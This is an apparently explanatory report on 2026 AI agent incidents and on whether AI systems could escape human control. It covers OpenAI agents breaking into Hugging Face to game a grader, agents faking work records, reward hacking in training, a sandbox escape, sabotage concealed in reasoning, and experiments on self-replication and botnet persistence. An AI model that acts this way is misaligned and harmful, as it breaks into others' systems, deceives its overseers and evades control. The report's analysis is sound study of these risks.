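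Also in September, news emerged that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian national healthcare database, the portal for the Medicare public insurance scheme. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that the agent was doing research at the time, and that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches. Nobody has explained what that number counts, so it should carry little weight for now.

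The most recent case arose from a security researcher's test rather than an AI company's. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports that an AI hacking tool broke into the American technology company WorkOS on 25 October. The researcher was testing Artex, the free program that the suspect in the South Korean bank hacks also used, when it began operating outside its test environment. It found an old internal application that WorkOS had mistakenly left open to the internet, logged in with an easily guessed credential and downloaded customers' contact details and business correspondence.

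WorkOS noticed five days later, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of the system. By then the download was complete. The researcher came forward, called it an accident and said he had deleted the data. WorkOS and an outside firm confirmed from his technical records that his tool was responsible. Nobody has yet explained publicly how the tool got out, so it's unclear how much of the fault lay with his setup.

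METR had documented 44 incidents when The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Not all of them were attacks, since some involved agents breaking out of test environments and others involved agents faking results. The list also can't show how common the behaviour is, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident.

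A few sources give enough data to calculate a rate. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, all of them in ten runs (about 8 per cent). For the Hugging Face attack, the rate depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, of which at most about 3.5 per cent took part. But of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack accelerated, more than 90 per cent joined. Most of those agents were already looking for ways to cheat, so they are a poor sample of agents in general. The figure still suggests that once some agents had started the attack, it took little to get the others to join.

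### The pauses in training

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack and of models derived from it. In August it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

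Incidents continued despite these measures. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

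By December the British institute had published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least some of the paused work had evidently resumed.

### Three explanations

People explain these attacks in three main ways, and each leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | Ordinary use | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Badly configured tests | Attacks are rare when tasks are solvable and safeguards are on | Little change, as long as the tests are sound |
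| Reward hacking | Attacks happen on long, difficult tasks where only the result counts | Agents find more forbidden shortcuts, unless training stops rewarding them |
| An aim of the agent's own | Attacks happen even when they don't help with the task, and agents hide them from people | Agents pursue the aim more effectively and hide it better |

The tests were badly configured. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. OpenAI reports that when it repeated ExploitGym with the standard instructions and software from its public products, agents attacked infrastructure outside their task less than a hundredth as often. This result is preliminary and favours OpenAI's own products, but it is the best available evidence that ordinary use is much safer than the July tests.

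Even much safer agents may not be safe enough if they are widely used. Suppose an agent attacks something outside its task once in every 10,000 long assignments. Someone who gives it ten such assignments a week could expect one attack about every 19 years. But if a company's customers gave its agents a million a day, the agents would carry out about 100 attacks every day.

Bad configuration also explains how the agents could attack Hugging Face better than it explains why they did. A locked-down test would have kept them away from it, but they knew it was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

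### How training can reward a break-in

Reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way that a task's designers did not intend, can start in training. Developers train agents partly by giving them tasks and scoring the results. Training makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever it did in high-scoring attempts, so if it cheats undetected and scores well, it becomes more likely to cheat again.

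OpenAI found examples when it reviewed the research model's training. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular "updated" time, but the website it was using had no setting for this. The agent took full administrative control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI also found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run.

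The reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and Hugging Face describe an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. By its classifications, 97 of them were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was learning about the grader for around 60 per cent of the agents and finding solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent. The researchers had no time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives often overlap. The difference still matters, because keeping the answers off the internet won't stop agents that attack to learn how to fool a grader.

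In both accounts the agents were trying to get a passing score, so both fit reward hacking. The agents' self-sacrifice fits less well. Several agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents. One hesitated to give up a large remaining budget until others persuaded it. An agent pursuing only its own score would have had little reason to agree, unless it already expected to fail.

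OpenAI says it had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and that the habit carried over to a channel it had never approved. If so, score-chasing only partly explains what the agents did. Training had also rewarded persistence and cooperation, and the agents applied both to something nobody wanted them to do.

Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* lists conditions that make unintended hacking more likely: a very hard or impossible task, agents with a wide range of tools, and scoring that counts only the final answer and ignores harm to others. A programmer who tells an agent to fix a stubborn bug overnight might create all these conditions. Zack Korman of the AI security firm Embroidery told ITPro that an agent is unlikely to commit a crime in the background of a conversation, but that the risk rises dramatically when someone gives it a long,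 difficult task and walks away.

It is unclear how much instructions help. Infosecurity Magazine cites METR research from 2025 in which telling models not to cheat made almost no difference, whereas OpenAI reports an improvement of more than a hundredfold. OpenAI changed the surrounding software as well as the instructions, and its models are newer, so both results could be right.

### Did the agents have an aim of their own?

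Wijk and colleagues found very little effort by the agents to hide their aims from people. Agents pursuing some purpose unrelated to their tests should have tried to hide it. At least 20 per cent of the agents showed interest in altering the records of their work, and about 7 per cent managed to fake parts of them in small trials, but in the cases the researchers saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated grader. The agents also often tried to get past automated security checks that blocked their next step, but they rarely considered how to avoid detection by people.

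The agents also did not put much value on their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, which would be unusual for agents planning to escape.

Less reassuringly, the researchers found no agents that alerted a human in roughly 1,300 transcripts, and between three and six that considered it. Of the 100 agents whose reasons they classified, 66 showed an interest in credentials or shared infrastructure beyond what their tests required. Access to other people's systems is useful for almost any task, so an agent can start collecting it without having an aim of its own.

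The investigation could easily have missed a rare agent with a hidden purpose. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading, and acknowledged that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The terms of the investigation also excluded how training produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the sort of access American air crash investigators get.

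Even so, the evidence is good enough to reject the idea that a secret aim drove the attack as a whole. Hundreds of agents wrote openly about fooling a grader, and their actions matched what they wrote. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, nevertheless called the attack "a major warning shot". A reader replied that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete the task. Both could be right, since an agent that breaks into a company's servers does the same harm even if it is trying to pass a test.

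### Do tests of hacking invite hacking?

Sceptics can fairly object that OpenAI was running models with their safeguards off and had told them to hack. Anthropic's three break-ins also happened during hacking tests, and the tool that entered WorkOS was built for hacking. An agent already looking for flaws in one system needs to change its behaviour only slightly to look for them in another.

But professional security testers work under the same kind of instruction. A client permits them to attack certain systems and expects them to leave all others alone. ExploitGym's instructions were even narrower, because they specified the vulnerability as well as the target.

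According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the British institute tested an early version of the model in a fully simulated environment with its hacking safeguards off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack against targets outside its assignment. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they get from somebody else. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs.

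Astra went out of bounds nearly five times as often as Sol, which the invitation to hack alone does not explain. The figures count only completed attacks, however, so they don't prove that Astra was more willing to attack. The results would be about the same if both models had tried in 40 per cent of runs, with Astra succeeding in 73 per cent of its attempts and Sol in 16 per cent. It makes little difference to the owner of the out-of-scope system whether Astra, the newer model, is less obedient or just better at hacking, because greater skill without greater restraint also means more successful attacks that nobody requested.

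Agents have also attacked systems during tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. In May an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach, and it tried to break through the software store to get to the internet. The agent that took over a machine to change the time on a post was not in a hacking test either, and the one that entered the Australian database was doing research. These cases are fewer and less well documented than those from hacking tests. They show that agents can attack systems without being asked to hack, but they don't show how often this happens in offices and homes.

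### What the cases establish

Some capable AI agents therefore do act without instruction under some conditions, including agents that had noted in writing that they were out of bounds. The best explanation for the Hugging Face attack is reward hacking, together with habits of persistence and cooperation that training had strengthened. Poor configuration explains why the attack got so far. Estimating the risk in ordinary use would require AI companies to publish both the number of incidents and the number of long tasks their agents perform.

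All of these incidents were containment failures rather than losses of human control. Hugging Face cancelled the credentials and OpenAI shut down the models, although the tool at WorkOS had finished its download before anyone noticed. The agents in the Hugging Face attack made no known attempt to keep running when people cut them off, so the ease of stopping them is weak evidence that agents that resisted would be easy to stop.

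## Could an AI system spread across the internet and resist being shut down?

OpenAI could shut down the models behind the Hugging Face attack because they ran on its own computers. No single company could do that to a model that had copied itself onto thousands of strangers' devices. Amodei warned of something like this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He wrote that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sabin notes that Amodei gave few details of how this would happen and seemed to be extrapolating from the investigations into the Hugging Face attack.

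He warns of a botnet that both reaches the entire internet and persists. Ordinary botnets have persisted for years without coming close to controlling the internet.

### How ordinary botnets survive

The Mirai botnet of 2016 ran only in the memory of the devices it infected, so restarting an infected camera removed it from that camera. But other infected devices were constantly searching the internet for targets, and one of them could hijack the camera again within minutes if the owner hadn't changed the factory password. Mirai's creators also published its code, so other criminals could build their own versions.

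A botnet like this lasts as long as each infected device infects, on average, at least one more before being cleaned, so the individual copies don't have to resist removal.

Police usually disrupt a botnet by seizing the servers and web addresses that send commands to its devices, because the operator can't use the devices without them. Police used this method against four botnets in March 2026, since they could not have visited the owners of three million devices. But the devices remain as vulnerable as before, and another gang can hijack them.

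Internet providers can get the infected devices themselves cleaned by telling customers about the infection and restricting their connections to a short list of safe websites. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* describes this as very effective against Mirai. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian article, says that isolating infected networks cleared 92 per cent of Mirai in 14 days. A provider can only do this for its own customers, so the figure is weak evidence about infections elsewhere.

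### An internet without a central switch

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News that the internet's variety protects it. It consists of many separate networks, joined by millions of routers that come from different manufacturers and run different operating systems. "There is no central switch to flip," he said, adding that the internet's design lets it survive the loss of any part.

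Misra is right that nobody can seize the internet at a single point, but the services people use on it are much more concentrated. In October 2016, criminals used Mirai to attack Sony's PlayStation Network and in the process overwhelmed Dyn, a company that translated website names into the numerical addresses computers use. According to Engadget, Amazon, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter went offline for many users in the United States and parts of Europe. The internet's routers kept working, and Dyn restored its service the same day.

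AI may also make variety among devices a weaker defence. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a study of Mirai, told Engadget that Mirai already ran on devices with different processors, but a person had to adapt it to each one. An AI agent could do that work instead. Bailey doesn't think Anthropic has shown this convincingly, and he expects AI to change the costs of attack and defence rather than create new kinds of attack.

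The lack of a central switch also makes things harder for defenders, because nobody can remove a program from many networks at once after it has spread. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, compared rogue agents to an invasive species that displaces what lived there before. Matt Chessen of the research organisation RAND told CBS News that AI would get its way, adding that "we don't know how, but we know it's going to". That prediction doesn't answer Misra, because it includes no way past the obstacle he points to.

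### Moving and running a large model

Mirai's program was smaller than a typical phone photo. A language model is much larger, and its parameters have to reach a device before the model can run there. Compressed to four bits each, 30 billion parameters take up 15 gigabytes and download in 20 minutes at 100 megabits a second. A trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes and download in about 11 hours at the same speed.

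Home connections often send data much more slowly than they receive it. If an infected device can send only 10 megabits a second, passing on the smaller model takes more than three hours, and passing on the larger one takes more than four and a half days.

Transfers of this size can also give an attacker away. According to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, the security expert who commented on the PHP attacks, said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each newly hacked machine would be very noticeable. This objection is strong for large models on company networks but weaker for small models on home networks, because few people monitor their home traffic and 15 gigabytes is about what five hours of high-definition video uses.

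Running the model is harder than moving it. To work at a useful speed, a model has to fit into a machine's working memory, and few people own a machine with 500 gigabytes of it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told CBS News that AI agents would have to obtain advanced chips, which are scarce and subject to export restrictions, and that they would need human help to get many more. Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas thinks that criminals face the same limit, and that the danger will come only when they have enough dedicated computing power for long enough.

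### What Anthropic's small models did

Anthropic addressed the objections about size and computing power on 12 October. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argue that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. They concede that such a model might take days to double its number of copies, but think defenders would struggle to stop it because no single server would be running it.

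In one of Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with nine billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, they split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the boxes cost about $55 each and together produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, generating 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, would take about 43 minutes.

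The test that came closest to replication used eight simulated devices on a closed network. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, spread a working language model to all eight devices in four of five trials, and to seven in the fifth. It was the only open-weight model in the test to complete the whole cycle by itself.

However, GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. It takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed a different model, with only eight billion parameters, on each device. The test also did not require a break-in, because the simulated devices needed no login. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that the result is therefore an upper bound on success in the real world, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Some cheap TV boxes do leave the factory with similarly open access, according to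 volny.centrum.cz's Czech article *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, though standard Android devices have several layers of protection.

The only open-weight model that could manage the whole process was too big for the devices, and the models that might fit were unreliable. Those with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed many of the separate steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. They also made poor use of a larger model's help when they could ask for it. But when copies of the nine-billion-parameter model left notes for their successors, their success rate at one step, setting up a model on a new device, rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent.

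### How much computing power a botnet would have

Zhou and Freeman estimated what an AI botnet could do if it were as big as Kimwolf, an ordinary botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak. If each copy of the 26-billion-parameter model ran on 15 devices, the botnet could run about 133,000 copies. Their combined output would equal that of roughly 40 H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, or about five servers with the usual eight chips each.

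The estimate largely supports Thickstun's objection. It may even be too high, because the 15 boxes in the test shared a fast local network, whereas hijacked boxes in different homes would communicate over the internet. A real botnet might also include more powerful machines, which would raise the total. But pooling the output of many TV boxes wouldn't make any single copy faster, so an agent that had to react to defenders within minutes would be of little use at 0.39 tokens a second.

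Setting up a model on each new device would also be slow. Zhou and Freeman estimate that it would take 28 to 51 hours if the nine-billion-parameter model did the work at the speed of the TV boxes, and 71 to 150 hours for the larger model. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 years of an agent's time, even at the fastest rate. A conventional worm, by contrast, can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes.

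The task is less hopeless than that number makes it look, because the copies would work at the same time. If each copy made another every 28 hours, the number of infected devices would grow from one to two million in about 25 days, after 21 doublings. At 51 hours per copy, it would take about 45 days. These times are minimums because they assume that every attempt works, vulnerable devices never run out and nobody removes any copies.

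### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman expect a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. They call this a rough estimate based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability, so a small model could reach the same score and still fail at replication. Even if a small model matched GLM-5.2 at replication, it would have shown only that it could spread through an unsecured network.

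Zhou and Freeman's forecast is still easier to check than Amodei's, because anyone with a new small model could repeat the eight-device test. No outside team is known to have done so, and nobody has publicly shown such a small model completing the whole cycle. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have expected to start worrying around the summer of 2027, about half a year later than Zhou and Freeman's date but within Amodei's 12 months.

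Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap TVs was not a security crisis and called the post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Anthropic also had a commercial reason to seek attention, since it filed to go public soon afterwards.

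Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the setup to succeed. He is right about self-replication and hacking, because GLM-5.2 installed a different model and didn't have to break in. The lack of agency matters less if a criminal releases the model, since the criminal can supply the goal. His claim about the setup is overstated, because every other open-weight model in the test failed even though the setup was easy.

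Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried. He said a worm able to improvise ways to hijack devices could be hard to contain if it didn't depend on a central service. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought it reasonable to consider the scenario after three months of revelations about rogue agents, but warned against treating it as a prediction. She said the likelihood is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

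Some of the alarm comes from claims that go beyond the experiments. In a post on X, Anthropic suggested that a rogue swarm could fight attempts to remove it and break into data centres to grow faster, according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*. Neither claim is among the post's main results. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had not demonstrated replication through commercial data centres, and Tom's Hardware notes that the company didn't test the models against real security controls.

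### Other tests of self-replication

Before Anthropic's post, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already studied the problem with its RepliBench tests. They cover four abilities: obtaining resources, copying a model's parameters out of the developer's systems, installing them on new machines, and staying there for long periods. In the first results, AISI found that the leading models posed no credible threat of self-replication but succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly.

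The models' weak points matter more here than their average score. They were good at using the websites of companies that rent out computing power, but AISI found that they struggled to install copies on new machines and to keep their access. An AI system would need both of these abilities to resist being shut down.

By December 2025, AI models' success rates on the UK AI Security Institute's self-replication tests had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble getting and keeping access to new computers. It had no evidence that any model had spontaneously tried to replicate.

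In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, also tested the break-in. Some of the models it tested exploited flaws in web applications, stole credentials, moved model files to another machine and started a new copy there. Jeffrey Ladish, the group's director, said people were rapidly approaching the point where no one could shut down a rogue AI.

The experiment doesn't support a statement that strong. Palisade told the models to replicate and placed vulnerabilities on the target machines for them to find, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look far less frightening on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. But he thought the experiment was probably the first time a model had exploited vulnerabilities to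 copy itself to a new server.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, describes a separate university prototype. Its agent detected vulnerabilities about 80 per cent of the time, exploited those it detected about 53 per cent of the time, and then replicated in 88 per cent of cases, with the help of ready-made tools. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 37 per cent for a complete attack.

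A worm can spread even if most of its attacks fail. If 37 per cent succeed, a copy that attacks three machines before defenders remove it will produce 1.1 new copies on average, just enough for the worm to spread. If they remove it after two attacks, it will produce only about 0.7, and the worm will die out. The speed of removal can therefore matter as much as the model's skill.

### Could defenders remove it?

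The Mirai figure gives a rough idea of how fast a replicator would have to spread. Clearing 92 per cent of infections in 14 days means removing about 16.5 per cent of the remaining infections each day. To grow despite removals at that rate, a replicator would have to double in number in less than about 3.8 days.

| Model doing the work | Time per copy if every attempt works | Time per copy if half the attempts work | Against cleaning at the Mirai rate |
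|---|---|---|---|
| Nine billion parameters | 1.2 to 2.1 days | 2.3 to 4.3 days | Grows if every attempt works; could go either way if half do |
| 26 billion parameters | 3 to 6.3 days | 5.9 to 12.5 days | Could go either way if every attempt works; shrinks if half do |

The calculation ignores how long the model takes to find and break into a device, so it favours the replicator. Many internet providers would do nothing, so the replicator could keep growing among their customers. Providers that did act would have to recognise the infections. According to Tom's Hardware, this would be easy, because moving parameters and running one model across many devices would create a lot of traffic. *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that Zhou and Freeman nonetheless expect AI botnets to adapt to defences.

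Police would have a harder time than with an ordinary botnet, depending on where the model runs.

| Type of botnet | What each hijacked device holds | Where defenders can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A small program that follows orders | At the command servers, or device by device |
| Directed by AI agents in a data centre | A small program that follows orders | At the command servers, at the computers running the model, or device by device |
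| Model spread across the devices | A small model or part of one | Device by device, or by blocking traffic between them |

Only the last type lacks a central point to switch off, and it is the slowest and least capable. Bailey expects a real AI botnet to be less extreme, with most devices running a small coordinating program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. If so, defenders could concentrate on the smaller number of machines that run the model.

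AI can also help people build fast worms that contain no model. Sabin reports that researchers at Calif, the firm behind the first working PHP attack, used AI to help build a worm that could hijack accounts on the messaging app WeChat and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking anything. The objections about size and computing power don't apply to such a worm. But it can't work out a new method when the flaw it exploits is patched, so a person or an AI agent elsewhere would have to update it.

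Defenders can't rely on safeguards inside the model either. Canal said there is no robust way to stop an open-weight model from acting as a worm. EquiStamp, working with the non-profit FAR.AI, found that almost any published method for removing safeguards worked. That leaves the familiar defences of patching, isolating devices and using good passwords. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on internet-connected devices, a rule that would have blocked Mirai's main way in.

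### A lasting nuisance or a takeover

A self-replicating AI system might survive for years on neglected video recorders and TV boxes while doing little harm, with internet providers in some countries removing it and those in others letting it return. Variants of the Mirai malware have lasted in much the same way. The evidence so far suggests that small models may soon be able to survive like this, though nobody has shown it outside a simplified test.

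Such a botnet could also cause serious trouble by flooding a company like Dyn with traffic, as Mirai did, or by stealing credentials from the home networks it had infiltrated. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti told Sabin that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could create meaningful disruption. But a botnet can already flood a target without a language model, so the model would add the most when the botnet met an unfamiliar device or defence.

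To take over the internet, a swarm would have to control machines far more important than TV boxes, including the large routers and data centres that professional staff maintain, and keep control while those staff tried to disconnect the machines. Bailey expects even misbehaving agents to struggle against well-secured devices. Gary Marcus doubts that AI agents could paralyse the internet, but accepts that they might cut off a region by hacking a power station. That could be a disaster for the region, though people elsewhere would still be online.

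Breaking into data centres is the step most likely to turn a swarm from a nuisance into something worse, but Anthropic did not demonstrate it. Zhou and Freeman estimate that two million hijacked devices would provide about as much computing power as 40 data-centre chips, so a swarm using a few hundred such chips would have several times the power of a botnet the size of Kimwolf. It could also run much larger models, which are better at breaking into other systems. But data-centre owners pay for the electricity and can switch the chips off, so the swarm would lose its main protection against being shut down unless it could hide there.

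## Does skill at exploitation make loss of human control a live threat?

A developer can switch off a model that runs only on the developer's computers. Unless somebody releases it, the model would have to get onto other computers before it could permanently escape human control, and skill at exploitation matters most at that step.

### Can software confine a system that breaks software?

Two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) argued in *How scary is Claude Mythos?* that the model could probably break out of any software that people used to confine it. A useful agent has to run code and reach at least part of a network. The sandbox around it, the filter on its network connection and the program that checks its permissions are all software, and they contain flaws that nobody has found. A model that is better than people at finding flaws can find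 one of these and get out. Wiblin said that this was his own inference and that Anthropic had not said it directly.

He supported it with an episode from Anthropic's tests. A simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape from a secured sandbox. The model built an exploit in several steps, reached the internet and emailed a researcher. The escape is evidence only of skill, because the model was told to attempt it. But the model also posted the exploit on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

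Wiblin later withdrew his claim that Mythos could break into "almost any computer on Earth", and in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* he gave even odds that people had overstated its skill. One of his reasons, that a model may find serious flaws in a system but be unable to combine enough of them to get through, also applies to breaking out. His original argument has grown stronger since then, because GPT-6.2 Astra took over the defended network in the British institute's hardest test in all 12 attempts, though nobody was watching for alarms.

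But people can also use the same tools to strengthen the confinement. A developer can set a model to attack a copy of its sandbox, fix the flaws it finds, and repeat. The developer is in a much better position than the maker of the video recorder because it owns every machine involved and can patch them all the same day. It can also choose a small, simple sandbox, with less code that could contain flaws. Wiblin himself expects AI to make computers much more secure after what he calls an intermediate period.

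This reply holds only if people first search the confinement for flaws, using a model at least as good as the one inside. That is difficult with a new model, because its predecessor may miss flaws that the new model can find, and the new model can check its own confinement only if the developer trusts it to report everything it finds. The developer could avoid this problem by running the new model without any network connection at first, which would leave it no connection to exploit, but the model would be much less useful until the developer connected it.

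Wiblin's argument also assumes that the model finds a way out before people fix the flaw or notice the attempts. Mythos Preview's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, and a search on that scale inside a sandbox would leave traces. But traces help only if somebody acts on them. In June, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert about its agents and let the run continue.

Even good confinement may fail somewhere if enough organisations have to maintain it. Suppose 50 organisations run equally capable models, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting one escape. The chance of at least one escape in a year is then about 40 per cent. The confinement argument is therefore a good reason to expect more containment failures, but most of the steps needed for a lasting loss of control would come after the escape.

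### What a lasting loss needs besides exploits

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control requires AI systems with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity to do so. For the opportunity to exist, people must deploy the systems where they have, or can gain, the access to do harm. Skill at exploitation contributes to the ability and can also create the opportunity, because an agent that breaks into a system gains access that nobody gave it. This skill doesn't make a harmful tendency more likely.

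Much of the evidence about AI abilities and tendencies comes from laboratories. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, examined how well 19 studies measured what they claimed to, and how far their results would apply in real use. It rated the evidence as a whole "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports the risk, but with serious limitations. The rating is not a probability. None of the studies did well on real-world relevance, and the reviewers suspect that studies of the most dangerous abilities never will, because responsible researchers can't test those abilities under realistic conditions. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the incidents of 2026, which happened on real systems.

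To cause a lasting loss of human control, an AI system would first need an aim that outlived the task it was given. Training can produce unintended aims. In one experiment described in the International report, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. But a misdirected aim within one task is much less dangerous than an aim that drives a system for months, whatever its task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to pass their tests, and investigators found no larger purpose behind the attack.

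The system would also need money or computing power. In February, according to the International report, models could not reliably pass the identity checks of companies that rent out computers. Stolen accounts can get around these checks. The Hugging Face agents stole credentials, but nobody has reported that they used them to run copies of themselves elsewhere. Hijacked household devices are too weak to run a large model, so the system would need space in a data centre whose owner either hadn't noticed it or was accepting its money.

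In laboratory tests, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" have also disabled simulated oversight and then given false accounts of what they had done. Wiblin found further evidence of concealment in Anthropic's documents on Mythos Preview. Anthropic examined activity inside the model and, in about 29 per cent of tests, found signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested, even when it wrote nothing about this. When researchers changed that activity so that the model treated a test as a real conversation, it behaved worse. Good results in safety tests may therefore partly reflect the model's ability to recognise a test.

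Developers also read a model's chain of thought to catch bad plans early, but this works only if training hasn't taught the model to leave such plans out. In about 8 per cent of one type of training episode for Mythos Preview, an error let the scoring program see the chain of thought. Anthropic thought this might have affected the model's ability to keep secrets but couldn't tell how much.

In another test, outside testers led the model to believe it had already begun sabotaging AI safety research. A later version continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its written reasoning didn't match its actions 65 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for earlier models. If both figures apply to the same version, it continued the sabotage and obscured it in about one case in 20. This is worrying, but misleading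 someone who reads the model's reasoning is far easier than hiding a large operation from network staff for months.

Computers need electricity and repairs, so an AI system would also need some control over the physical world to survive indefinitely. No AI system is known to have kept control of a power station or data centre against its owners' will. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that disruption alone can cause humans to lose control, even if no AI system gains it. For example, an agent that wrecked a region's power grid could leave people there able to run very little. But it would also cut power to its own copies in the region, so this kind of disruption would make it harder for the agent to survive.

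An AI system might also get people to act for it. Marcus told CBS News that an AI could impersonate humans and issue false commands. Big Technology describes a report that armed American troops nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's inaccurate output, before the military called off the operation at the last second. No AI system planned this, but the incident suggests that people may act on false information from an AI even when the stakes are very high.

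Finally, people would have to fail to stop the system. The response to the Hugging Face attack was slow, but it worked, and no one has described a case in which people tried for weeks to shut down an AI system and failed. The International report warns that competition may push companies to cut back on safeguards that take time or money, which would make a slow response more likely.

### Amodei's inference from the Hugging Face attack

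Amodei argues that a swarm of agents with "greater capabilities but a similar level of misalignment" could have done catastrophic damage, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. He had already written in June that "serious AI autonomy risks may not be far behind" the risks to cybersecurity.

The inference that more capable agents would do more damage is reasonable. In pursuit of the same test scores, they could have broken into more companies, and they might have destroyed data if that had helped. The inference that they would try to persist is weaker, because agents trying to pass a test have little use for a botnet once the test is over.

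Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, according to the introduction to his November lectures (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). In his view, the main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. He thinks a swarm could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed.

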